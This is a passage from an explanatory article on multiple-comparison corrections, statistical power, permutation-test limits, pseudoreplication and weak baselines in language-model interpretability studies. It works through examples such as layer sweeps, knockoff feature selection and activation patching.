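The two corrections did differ in another analysis. To check that the result didn't depend on a particular choice of measures, Singh and colleagues recalculated the score for all 63 possible subsets of the six measures. For mathematical word problems, they reported the share of subsets with a significantly positive score, which varied across the four combinations of model and software:

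| Correction | Significant subsets |
|---|---|
| None | 84.1–90.5% |
| Holm | 65.1–84.1% |
| BH | 84.1–90.5% |

BH changed nothing because so many subsets passed. With 53 of 63 subsets significant, the BH cutoff is 53 × 0.05/63 = 0.042, so it could remove only results with p-values between 0.042 and 0.05. Holm's cutoff after 41 findings is much stricter, at 0.05/22 = 0.0023. The FDR is the better fit because the claim concerns the general pattern and no single subset matters. But the subsets share measures and use the same 50 questions, so the 53 significant subsets amount to far fewer than 53 separate confirmations.

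### An AI system that chose 141 hypotheses

In *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an AI system to study scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. One part of the system ran experiments on the models' activations. Another part read all the results so far and proposed two to four new hypotheses, such as that genes that regulate one another lie close together in the activations. The system tested 141 hypotheses in 52 rounds over about 16 hours.

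Kendiukhov then corrected all 141 together. 84 were significant with BH at q = 0.05, and 67 with Bonferroni. But only about 27 had passed the main control chosen for them, and fewer than 15 the strictest one.

More hypotheses passed Bonferroni than passed their own main control because of how Kendiukhov calculated the p-values. When an experiment had no direct p-value, he counted how often its result exceeded 95% of the results from randomized data, then calculated the probability of at least that many successes by chance. For example, a hypothesis that succeeded in four of six independent conditions would have a p-value of about 0.00009, well below Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.00035. But Kendiukhov called a finding robust only if it held in every tissue and with both ways of dividing the genes. A hypothesis could therefore pass the correction by succeeding more often than chance would explain,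 even if it failed in some conditions.

The strictest control compared each result with the highest threshold from several kinds of randomized data. Kendiukhov describes this control as more stringent than Bonferroni, but it addresses a different problem. It tests whether a simpler explanation, such as the genes being active in the same cells, could produce the result.

Of the 18 headline findings, 15 passed both Bonferroni and BH, and three passed only BH. One of those three, a way of matching genes between the two models, failed when the system repeated it with more random seeds. Another held only in immune tissue. The third, that genes form loops in scGPT's activations, held in 11 of 12 layers in one tissue and in all 12 in two others. Bonferroni removed both the finding that failed to replicate and the one that held in almost every layer, so these cases favour neither correction.

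A larger problem is that the AI system chose later hypotheses by looking at earlier results. Benjamini and Hochberg assumed that researchers know the hypotheses in advance. Different early results would have led to different later hypotheses, and the family contains 141 hypotheses only because the search stopped when it did.

Frane's warning about correcting only for the tests actually run applies here. Suppose the system tests 20 independent features that have no relation to a label. It then proposes a 21st hypothesis, that the three features most correlated with the label predict it when combined, and tests this on the same data. The Bonferroni cutoff for 21 tests is 0.0024, but the last test will pass about half the time because the system chose those three features for their chance correlations. A valid correction would have to cover every combination the system might have proposed.

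BH is also weak in such a search because the system follows a successful hypothesis with variations that are likely to succeed too, and each success loosens the cutoff for unrelated results. Nearly every hypothesis from the 70th onward tested whether something improved on the same geometric measure. Kendiukhov argues that the corrections are conservative because later tests refine earlier ones and are positively dependent. Dependence makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary, but it doesn't offset the bias from choosing hypotheses and testing them on the same data.

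New data can address this bias. Kendiukhov rechecked several of the main findings on kidney tissue, which the AI system had never proposed using, and kept all the settings fixed. The geometric measure improved the identification of regulatory gene pairs by 0.077 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.026 in the original tissues. The loops appeared in only 6 of 12 layers. These results are more informative about the two findings than either correction, because the kidney data were not used to choose those findings.

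### Knockoffs for learned features

Sparse autoencoders create another kind of screening problem, because thousands of overlapping features may correlate with the same label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the FDR with knockoffs, which don't require p-values. A knockoff is a synthetic decoy that the researcher generates for a feature without using the labels. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original.

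Enkhbayar applied the method to layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, of which he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Generate a decoy for each of the 512 features.
2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from all 1,024 features and decoys, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
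3. For each feature, subtract the size of its decoy's weight from the size of its own weight. Call the difference W.
4. Select the features whose W is at least some threshold t.

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, it is interchangeable with its decoy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative features have W at or above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

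$$\frac{1+\text{number of features with } W\le -t}{\text{number of features with } W\ge t}\le q$$

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys beat their originals by the same margin. Because the numerator is at least 1, the method can never select fewer than ten features at q = 0.1, so it is unsuitable when researchers expect two or three real features.

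The evidence supports a much narrower claim than Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 25% of the 512 features carry genuine information about sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

The FDR guarantee requires decoys that reproduce the joint distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although the paper says the method does not assume normality. Autoencoder features are far from normal. One of the ten strongest is active on only 5% of the sentences, whereas a normally distributed decoy almost never equals zero. An uninformative feature and its decoy may therefore not be interchangeable, and the true FDR could be higher or lower than 10%. Running the method on shuffled or simulated labels would help show how much this matters.

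The most active features were chosen without using the labels, so this step doesn't bias the comparison with the decoys. But it discarded 98% of the dictionary, including rare features that might respond strongly to sentiment. The method also can't show that the 383 unselected features are noise, because a feature may track sentiment well and still receive no weight if another feature carries the same information.

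The paper also cites as evidence that the average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest. Some gap is inevitable, because the method selects features for having a high W. Taking the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar also interprets features with strongly negative values as misleading, but the method uses such values to estimate what chance produces.

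All the results come from one layer, one dataset and one random seed. The paper reports a classifier accuracy of 77.4% on the training sentences but doesn't report accuracy on new ones. A new seed would produce new decoys and could change which features pass, so repeating the procedure with different seeds would show how stable the list is.

Even a correct selection would show only that a feature helps predict the labels of these sentences. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this does not show that the feature has a causal role. A feature that responds to the word "dreadful" would help predict a negative review whether or not Pythia uses it for anything. The 129 features are best treated as candidates for experiments that change each feature and measure the effect on the model's output.

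## What a correction costs when the study is small

A correction lowers power because it makes every test in the family harder to pass, including the tests at locations with real effects. Power in language model research was already low. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined published claims that a new model was more accurate than an older one on standard benchmarks. They estimated that only 46% of these comparisons had adequate power, which by convention means at least 80%. Most of the benchmarks had more than a thousand test items, whereas a layer sweep may involve 32 tests on only 40 prompts.

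### Power under Bonferroni

Suppose a researcher measures a patching effect on many prompts and tests whether its average differs from zero in either direction. Let δ be the true average effect divided by the standard error, which is how much the measured average typically varies between samples of prompts. In these units, the measured average is roughly normal with mean δ and standard deviation 1.

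With Bonferroni over m locations, the effect is significant if it lies more than c_m from zero. A standard normal variable lands that far out, on one side or the other, with probability 0.05/m. If Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable falls below x, then

$$\text{power} = \Phi(\delta - c_m) + \Phi(-\delta - c_m)$$

The second term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which is negligible unless the true effect is tiny.

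For a single test, the cutoff is 1.96, and power is 80% when δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Correcting for twelve layers raises the cutoff to 2.87. A true effect with δ = 2.80 is now just below the cutoff, so the test misses it slightly more than half the time.

| Locations | Cutoff, in standard errors | Power if 80% alone | Power if 50% alone | Power if 30% alone | Sample needed to keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
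| 1 | 1.96 | 80% | 50% | 30% | 1 × |
| 12 layers | 2.87 | 47% | 18% | 8% | 1.75 × |
| 32 layers | 3.16 | 36% | 11% | 4% | 2.04 × |
| 144 heads | 3.58 | 22% | 5% | 2% | 2.49 × |
| 1,024 heads | 4.06 | 10% | 2% | 0.4% | 3.06 × |

These figures are for one location at a time. If four of 32 layers have effects that a single test would detect 80% of the time, and the layers are independent, uncorrected tests find all four in 41% of studies. The Bonferroni correction lowers that to less than 2%. Holm's method is no better at finding a lone effect, because its first cutoff is the same as Bonferroni's.

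### Buying the power back with more prompts

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so doubling δ takes four times as many prompts. To keep 80% power over m locations, the researcher must multiply the sample by

$$\left(\frac{c_m + 0.84}{1.96 + 0.84}\right)^2$$

This gives the last column of the table. A study that needs 40 prompts to test one layer needs about 70 to test 12 layers, 82 to test 32 layers and 123 to test 1,024 heads.

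The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of tests because the normal distribution has thin tails. A small increase in the cutoff removes a large share of the chance results, so the cutoff rises only from 2.87 to 4.06 when the family grows from 12 tests to 1,024. Going from one test to two takes 21% more data, while going from 1,024 to 2,048 takes only 7% more.

That is reassuring for a researcher who can generate more prompts, but one who has a fixed set of 40, or who would have to train new models, can detect only larger effects. Compared with a single test, correcting for twelve layers raises the smallest effect that the study can detect with 80% power by 32%, and correcting for 1,024 heads raises it by 75%.

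When a study has very low power, the correction accounts for only part of the extra sample it needs. A single test with 30% power would need 3.8 times its sample to reach 80% power without a correction, and 6.7 times its sample with a correction for twelve layers.

These calculations assume that the effect stays the same size as the sample grows, but for a probe, more training data may increase the effect. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict a language model's errors beyond what its output confidence revealed. For one small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the probe scored very low with fewer than about 400,000 training tokens and reached its full score above about 540,000. The low scores varied little when Carmichael retrained the probe from different starting points, so the error bars were narrow even though the probe had too little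 data.

### The extra penalty with four or five seeds

The normal distribution is a good approximation when the researcher has many prompts. With four or five training seeds, the standard error is only a rough estimate. The seeds may agree closely by luck, which makes the standard error too small and an ordinary effect look very large relative to it. The t-test allows for this by raising the cutoff, and it raises it much more at strict significance levels.

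With five seeds, the two-sided cutoff is 2.78 standard errors for one test and 5.89 when corrected for twelve. With four seeds, it rises from 3.18 to 7.94. Each test in the table would have 80% power if run alone, which requires a larger true effect when the sample is smaller.

| Sample | One test | 12 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many prompts | 80% | 47% | 36% |
| 12 prompt pairs | 80% | 37% | 23% |
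| 5 seeds | 80% | 22% | 10% |
| 4 seeds | 80% | 18% | 8% |

A researcher with five seeds would need nine to regain 80% power after correcting for twelve layers. That is about the same proportional increase as for prompts, but four more training runs may take far more compute than thirty more prompts.

*Refit the Probe* shows how little four seeds can establish when their results vary widely. In one experiment, the researcher repeatedly removed directions from a small model's activations at one layer until a probe could read almost nothing about the task there, or until 100 directions were gone. The task was to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones. For Mamba, a model that processes text without attention, this removed an average of 46% of the accuracy above chance, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across the seeds. That average is 2.3 standard errors from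 zero, which gives a p-value of 0.02 under the normal distribution but 0.10 under the t distribution. This result is therefore not significant even before correction. The paper bases its conclusion on the pattern across 15 combinations of model and task, which is sensible given how much the individual results vary.

### The smallest p-value that shuffling can give

A permutation test with B null draws also cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), because the real result counts as one of the arrangements. With 100 draws, the minimum is 0.0099. Bonferroni correction over twelve layers requires a p-value below about 0.0042, so no layer can pass, however large its effect.

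*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing trained networks with randomized ones and notes that 20 draws are enough to allow a p-value below 0.05, which is true for a single test. The paper compared each layer of BERT with the same layer in 100 randomized copies. When probes were used to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The paper describes no correction across layers. With a Bonferroni correction over BERT's twelve layers, even a layer that beat all 100 copies would have an adjusted p-value of 0.12.

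A study can also pass correction only narrowly. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, tested whether activations reflect the state of mind that a sentence expresses, from despair to compassion. The study used 636 sentences and ran ten tests, one for each combination of five models and two kinds of label. In every test, the real result was stronger than all 200 shuffled results, so all ten p-values were 1/201, or 0.00498. Multiplying by ten to correct for the number of tests gives 0.0498, just under the 0.05 threshold. With an eleventh test, the corrected value would have been 0.0547.

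Zhao chose layer 24 of one model after a preliminary sweep, partly because that layer predicted the labels well. The other candidate layers therefore arguably belong in the family, which would bring it to more than ten tests. The effects are still strong, with the probes explaining 63% to 79% of the variation in the scores of held-out sentences. If these results failed a correction, it would be because the test used too few shuffles, and running a few thousand more would show whether they pass.

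*Refit the Probe* used enough random baselines for its eight main tests to stay below 0.05 after correction. Four of the tests compared the effect of deleting a probe's direction with that of deleting each of 500 random directions, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/501. The other four used 200 random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the probe's, so their minimum was 1/201. If every test reached its minimum, Holm's adjusted values would be 0.016 for the first four and 0.020 for the rest. The reported values, all at most 0.02, are therefore about as low as the design allowed. In a sweep of 32 layers, even 500 baselines would have been too few, because the lowest adjusted value would be 0.064.

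Running only the minimum number of draws is unwise. Twelve layers require at least 239 draws, but with exactly 239, a layer passes only if no draw matches the real result. Suppose chance would produce a result that large once in 1,000 draws, which is well within the Bonferroni cutoff. The layer would still fail 21% of the time, because at least one of the 239 draws would match the real result. With 9,999 draws, it would almost certainly pass.

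Researchers sometimes avoid the limit by fitting a normal curve to a few null draws and reading the p-value from its tail. Carmichael ran ten shuffles at one layer of Pythia 1.4B. The probe's real score was 0.106, while the shuffled scores averaged −0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.036. The real score was higher than all ten shuffled scores, but ten shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09. The real score is also three standard deviations above the shuffled average, for which a normal curve gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0013. Accounting for the standard deviation being estimated from only ten values raises this to about 0.009. In a sweep of twelve layers, the two p-values would be adjusted to 0.016 and 0.11, and the choice between them would decide whether the result counted as significant. Both also assume that the tail is normal, which ten shuffles are too few to confirm.

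### When there is too little to rearrange

More computing lowers the smallest possible p-value only if there are more arrangements to try. If a researcher tests n prompt pairs by flipping the signs of their effects, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of flips. In a two-sided test, flipping every sign always gives a result as extreme as the real one, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/2ⁿ. It reaches this minimum only if all n effects have the same sign.

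| Tests under Bonferroni | Null draws needed | Prompt pairs needed for sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6 |
| 12 | 239 | 9 |
| 32 | 639 | 11 |
| 144 | 2,879 | 13 |
| 1,024 | 20,479 | 16 |

With five seeds, a two-sided sign-flip test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, even at a single location, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625. Nine pairs are just enough to reach significance after correcting for twelve layers, but only if all nine differ in the same direction at the layer in question. If each pair has a 90% chance of differing in the expected direction, all nine will do so only 39% of the time.

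The same limit applies to comparisons between groups of models. There are 70 ways to divide eight training runs into two groups of four, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/70, or 0.029. *Refit the Probe* compared models with and without one component on three tasks, and on two of the tasks each group had four seeds. With Bonferroni over the three tasks, a permutation test could not have found a significant effect on either of those two. The paper used a t-test, which has no such minimum but assumes roughly normal scores, and four seeds per group are too few to check that assumption.

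Carmichael faced this problem with Pythia, a set of language models trained on the same data in eight sizes. The two sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had probe scores of 0.105 and 0.106, while the other six ranged from 0.208 to 0.382. The two groups don't overlap, but there are only 28 ways to choose two models out of eight, so the p-value is 1/28, or 0.036, the lowest possible. Correcting for even one other comparison would raise it to 0.071.

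An ordinary t-test on the same eight scores gives a p-value of about 0.013. It assumes that both groups vary equally, which looks doubtful when two scores differ by 0.001 and the other six span 0.17. Carmichael instead added a third model with 24 layers and 16 heads, trained on a version of the data without duplicates. It scored 0.100. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, so the p-value fell to 0.012. The new run shows that the low score is repeatable, but it doesn't add another architecture.

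The figure of 0.036 also depends on Carmichael having had a reason to single out those two models before seeing their scores. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight sizes, four share a number of layers, a number of heads or an activation width that no other size has. If each of these four pairs would have prompted the same kind of explanation, the chance that one of them would have the two lowest scores is 4/28, or 14%.

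A study can also have enough arrangements and still lack power. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on pictures of printed words. One experiment measured whether two clues together, such as "input" and "sound", brought a model's activations closer to those for a target word, such as "microphone", than either clue did alone. The 96 items came from twelve grids of related words, and the grid was the unit of replication. Twelve grids allow 4,096 sets of sign flips, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value was 0.0002, and still only 0.003 after Holm's correction over thirteen models.

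Only one model, CLIP-B, passed the corrected test for both clues. SigLIP2-B failed it, although its 95% confidence intervals for both clues, which were not corrected for the thirteen models, lay above zero. With twelve grids, a one-sided t-test that has 80% power without correction has only about 33% power at Holm's first cutoff for thirteen tests. Requiring each model to pass for both clues lowers the power further. SigLIP2-B's failure is therefore weak evidence that it does not combine the clues.

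### What the maximum statistic and BH change

The lowest possible p-value in a maximum-statistic test does not depend on the number of locations, because the p-values are not multiplied by m. With 100 null draws, the adjusted p-value can be as low as 0.0099, whether the study tests twelve layers or 1,024 heads. If *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* had recorded the best layer's value in each of its 100 randomized networks, a layer that exceeded all of those values would have been significant.

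Power still depends on m, because the largest of many chance results tends to exceed the largest of a few. With six prompt pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031 however many heads are tested. But if 1,024 heads are independent and have no effect, all six pairs will agree in direction at about 32 of them by chance, and a head with a real effect would have to stand out from those.

The maximum-statistic test recovers more power when the layers are more strongly correlated. For one-sided tests over twelve layers, Bonferroni reduces power from 80% to 44%. With the cutoffs given earlier for the maximum statistic, power is 49% if every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, 56% at 0.75 and 65% at 0.9.

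BH helps when many locations have real effects. Its cutoff rises with the number of findings, so a p-value of 0.0099 can pass in a sweep of twelve layers if at least three layers have p-values that low. In a sweep of 32 layers, at least seven must. The gain in power also grows with the number of real effects. If 32 layers are independent and each real effect would have 80% power if tested alone, BH finds each effect about 46% of the time when four layers have one, compared with 36% for Bonferroni. When 16 layers have effects, BH finds each about 66% of the time.

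### Why significant effects look too large

When a small study finds a significant effect, the measured effect is usually too large. Card and colleagues illustrate this with two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of all people prefer B. A test with 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a two-sided test is significant in favour of B only if at least 18 of them (72%) prefer it. Every such result therefore overstates the true 65%, and on average they put the preference at 76%.

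A correction makes significant results exaggerate the true effect even more. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 65% at one of twelve layers, and the researcher tests it on 25 statements with the same two-sided test. Under Bonferroni, the probe needs 20 right answers, or 80%. It reaches that score about 8% of the time, and its accuracy then averages 82%. The probe's true advantage over guessing is 15 percentage points, but the significant results would show an average advantage of 32.

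The next table shows the average significant estimate as a multiple of the true effect, using the normal test from the start of this section.

| Locations under Bonferroni | Test with 80% power alone | Test with 30% power alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 × | 1.8 × |
| 12 | 1.30 × | 2.3 × |
| 32 | 1.37 × | 2.5 × |
| 1,024 | 1.62 × | 3.0 × |

The exaggeration comes from looking only at the significant results. The correction doesn't change the estimates, and if the researcher reports them for every layer, they are too high about as often as too low.

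A strict cutoff does make a significant result less likely to point in the wrong direction. If the true effect is half a standard error, about 9% of significant results have the wrong sign without correction, compared with about 4% under Bonferroni over twelve layers.

Exaggerated estimates can also make the next study too small. Suppose another team wants to confirm the probe's 82% accuracy and calculates that it needs 17 statements for 80% power. If the true accuracy is 65%, a test on 17 statements has only 23% power, so the team will probably fail to confirm a real finding.

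For the same reason, researchers should not calculate a study's power from the effect it found. A normal test whose result lands exactly on the cutoff will always appear to have had 50% power, whatever the true effect. Card and colleagues advise against such calculations and recommend simulating the study before collecting the data. For a layer sweep, their method would work as follows:

1. Assume an effect of a certain size at one or more layers, and choose realistic values for the variation between prompts and the correlation between layers.
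2. Generate thousands of artificial datasets with the planned number of prompts.
3. Run the planned test on each dataset, including the correction.
4. Count how often the test finds the layers with real effects, and compare the average significant estimate with the effect assumed in step 1.

Power is the share of simulated studies that reach significance. Exaggeration is how much the significant studies overestimate the true effect assumed in the simulation. Nobody knows the true effect in advance, so Card and colleagues recommend repeating the simulation for a range of plausible effect sizes.

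## What no correction repairs: dependent items and weak baselines

Every correction described so far takes the p-values, or the null draws behind them, as given and adjusts only for the number of tests. If a researcher counts dependent items as independent, or compares a result with too weak a baseline, the p-value at each location is wrong, and so is the corrected value.

### One sweep, counted in two ways

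Robbani tested whether Mistral-7B uses its representation of a person's demographic group when it predicts that person's survey answers. The study covers six types of group, each combining two attributes, such as age and political party. Each type has 12 pairs of groups, and each pair is tested on the 20 questions on which the two groups had disagreed most in real surveys, which gives 240 items per type.

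In each item, the prompt states that the respondent belongs to one group, the recipient, and asks a question. At the token that states the group, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer with those from a prompt about the other group, the donor. The patch's effect is how much closer it moves the model's predicted answers to the donor group's real answers. For each of the 32 layers, Robbani subtracted the effect of patching a randomly chosen layer from that layer's effect, then divided the average difference by its standard error to get a t statistic.

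The correction for 32 layers was a maximum-statistic test with sign flips, run in two versions. One flipped the signs of the 240 items separately. The other averaged the 20 items in each pair and flipped the signs of the 12 averages, using all 4,096 possible sets of flips. The last column of the table gives the p-value for layer 11 with no correction for the other layers.

| Type of group | Best of 32 layers, 240 items | Best of 32 layers, 12 pairs | Layer 11 only, 12 pairs |
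|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.27 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

Four of the six types have a significant layer when the 240 items are the sample, but none does when the 12 pairs are, although both versions use the same data and correct for the same 32 layers. The winning layer can also change. For race and religion, it is layer 1 with items as the sample and layer 8 with pairs.

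### Why correcting for layers doesn't help

The 20 items in a pair share a donor and a recipient. If the model's activations for one donor group have some quirk that pushes its predictions in a particular direction, the quirk can affect all 20 questions. Let ρ be the correlation between two items from the same pair, and k the number of items per pair. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent items by a factor of

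$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

Statisticians call this the design effect. The published t statistics allow a rough estimate of it, because the average effect at a layer is the same in both versions and only the standard error differs. For race and ideology at layer 11, t falls from 4.55 to 3.22. The standard error is therefore 1.41 times as large, the design effect is 2.0, and ρ is about 0.05. The same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.02 for religion and party at layer 8 and 0.09 for race and religion at layer 1.

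Even at ρ = 0.05, these correlations make the item-level standard error too small by a factor of 1.4. A single two-sided test at the 0.05 level then gives a false positive 16% of the time. Bonferroni over 32 layers lowers the cutoff to 0.0016, but the true false-positive rate at each layer is 2.4%, 15 times the intended rate. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 53%. The correction moves the cutoff further into the tail of the distribution, where the same underestimate of the standard error inflates the false-positive rate by a larger factor.

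The maximum-statistic test has the same weakness when the researcher flips items one by one. Flipping the 20 items separately lets their shared component cancel out, so the null draws vary less than real averages do. Flipping a whole pair at once preserves that component.

Adding questions would help much less than adding pairs. With ρ at 0.05, doubling the number of questions per pair reduces the standard error by 13%, while doubling the number of pairs reduces it by 29%. Even unlimited questions about the same 12 pairs would reduce it by only 28%.

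Even 12 may overstate the number of independent items. The 12 pairs have 24 places, but the age-and-party type has only 18 groups, so some groups must appear in more than one pair. Different pairs may also share questions, since a question that divides one pair of groups will often divide another.

### Finding the unit of replication

Counting dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends counting samples at the level where the experiment's conditions are "independently re-rolled". A network simulation that records a million packets in one run has a sample size of one. By the same reasoning, *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) combines all the interventions on one trained network into a single score and treats each training seed as one observation.

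*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of scoring rules for classifiers, deliberately includes a test that counts dependent results as independent. The test compares two versions of a penalty using 90 pairs of results, but many of these are two readings of the same trained model, and the paper estimates that this overstates the sample roughly tenfold. The difference is significant with 90 pairs, even after Holm's correction, but not when the paper counts independent cells. The average difference is the same size in both cases.

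Researchers can easily make this mistake even when they have a rule against it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* specifies the prompt as its unit of analysis but notes that one group of its analyses used 195 rows from only 75 prompts. If the rows from each prompt were near-copies, the standard errors in those analyses would be too small by a factor of about 1.6.

The right unit of analysis also depends on the claim. Twelve pairs can support a conclusion about demographic groups in Mistral-7B. The unit for a conclusion about language models in general is the model, and Robbani ran the patching sweep on only one.

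### What fixing the layer achieved

For race and ideology, layer 11 has a t statistic of 3.22 whether or not the other layers are in the test. Only 8 of the 4,096 sets of sign flips give layer 11 a value that high, so its uncorrected p-value is 0.0020. About 270 sets give at least one of the 32 layers a value that high, which makes the corrected p-value 0.066.

Bonferroni would have given 32 × 0.0020 = 0.064, almost the same as the maximum-statistic test, which usually gives a lower p-value than Bonferroni when layers are correlated. This is probably because layer 11's p-value of 0.0020 is unusually low for its t statistic of 3.22. With 12 pairs, that t normally has a one-sided p-value of 0.0041. If the other 31 layers reached 3.22 that often, the chances for all 32 would add up to about 0.13, and the overlap between layers would have cut that roughly in half.

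The p-value of 0.0020 is valid only if the patching results were not used to choose layer 11. Robbani instead chose it by searching 1,024 heads for the one whose distances between groups best match the survey. Head 16 in layer 11 repeatedly ranked in the top ten for different types of group. An earlier patching experiment at layer 11 used three other types, so Robbani had already chosen the layer before the patching study included race and ideology.

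Some doubts remain because the choice of layer 11 began with an informal look at top-ten lists, and nobody had registered it in advance. Both measurements also use the same model and the same survey answers, so they are not completely independent. Head 16 was the reason for choosing layer 11, but patching that head alone produced no significant shift in the right direction in any of the three types of group tested. The result came from patching all 32 heads in a type of group that the model represents comparatively poorly. It therefore supports an effect at layer 11, but not the reasoning behind the choice of that layer.

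The tests on the other types of group also belong in the family. Robbani corrected for 12 tests, covering six types of group at each of layers 11 and 1, which raises the p-value to 0.023. The earlier patching experiment had its own family of 24 tests. Some of those could have been the headline result instead, and combining the two families would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

Layer 1 stood out in the first sweep, which covered three types, but it did not pass the correction over 12 tests in any of the three types that Robbani added later. Its p-values in those types were 0.033, 0.12 and 0.77.

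### Why the best head looks too good

A correction also doesn't change the estimated size of the selected effect. In the search over 1,024 heads, the best head for age and party had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey, with a corrected p-value below 0.0005. That is strong evidence of a real match, but 0.74 is the highest of 1,024 noisy estimates, so it probably overstates the true correlation.

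Robbani re-estimated the correlation by choosing the best head using three wordings of the prompt and scoring it on a fourth. Robbani also chose the head using half of the groups and scored it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The correlation fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For race and religion, the weakest type, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. Selection may not explain the whole drop, because a single wording gives a noisier measurement than the average of four.

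The choice of head was also more consistent across the splits for religion and party than for race and religion. For religion and party, head 16 in layer 11 was chosen in 87 of the 200 splits, while for race and religion no head was chosen in more than 22. A researcher could therefore be confident that some head matches the survey for race and religion but have little idea which one.

### Better than chance, but better than what?

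Shuffling the group labels shows how well a head would match the survey if the model's arrangement of groups had nothing to do with opinion. But people with similar labels tend to have similar opinions, and similar labels produce similar activations. Robbani therefore measured how well the labels alone predict the survey distances, using a small separate model that converts text into vectors. The correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.64, depending on the type of group. After controlling for label similarity, the correlation between layer 11's head 16 and the survey fell from 0.67 to 0.35 for education and income. For race and religion, it fell to 0.23 and was no longer significant (p = 0.056).

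*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a broader version of this comparison, testing probes on a trained model against probes on 100 randomized copies of it. The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes at every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, though the gap widened in the later layers.

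A random network can do this well because it still gives each word distinct, though arbitrary, activations. A probe can learn from them that "boring" usually goes with a negative review, so the knowledge of sentiment comes from the probe.

Correcting for the number of layers does not fix a weak baseline. Suppose a probe classifies 600 of 1,000 balanced reviews correctly. The p-value against guessing is below one in a billion, and multiplying it by 12 or by 1,024 leaves it tiny. But if probes on random networks also average 600, the result is not evidence of anything the model learned.

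For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat guessing. The third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's word embeddings (the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer) and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. That fell to about 38% by the last layer of the random copies, but rose slightly in the trained model. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

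Comparison with a fully random network shows whether training made any difference, while comparison with a network where only the embeddings are trained shows whether the trained layers added anything to the embeddings. Neither comparison can show that a layer lacks information. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, noting that much of the information is already in the tokens and survives random processing.

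Features need such a baseline too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models of many sizes with ones trained on randomized versions of those models. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained models on standard measures, including automated ratings of interpretability. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

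In patching experiments, almost any large change to the activations affects the output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, therefore compares each intervention with an arbitrary change of the same size at the same place. Robbani found, surprisingly, that for race and religion, patching head 16 alone moved the predictions away from the donor group's real answers on average, and did worse than patching a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs. As a similar control, Robbani scrambled the order of the donor's 128 numbers. The scrambled patch changed the output twice as much but in no consistent direction, so the harm came from the content of the original patch and not merely from its size.

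### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats missing corrections as one form of estimation error, which standard statistics can fix. It says a more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

Its example is a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher disables B, the network still works perfectly, so A seems to explain its behaviour. Disabling A instead makes B seem to be the explanation. The two explanations are equally simple, and a p-value gives no reason to prefer either. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 can settle the matter, because the network then outputs 1, whereas the explanation based on B alone predicts 0.

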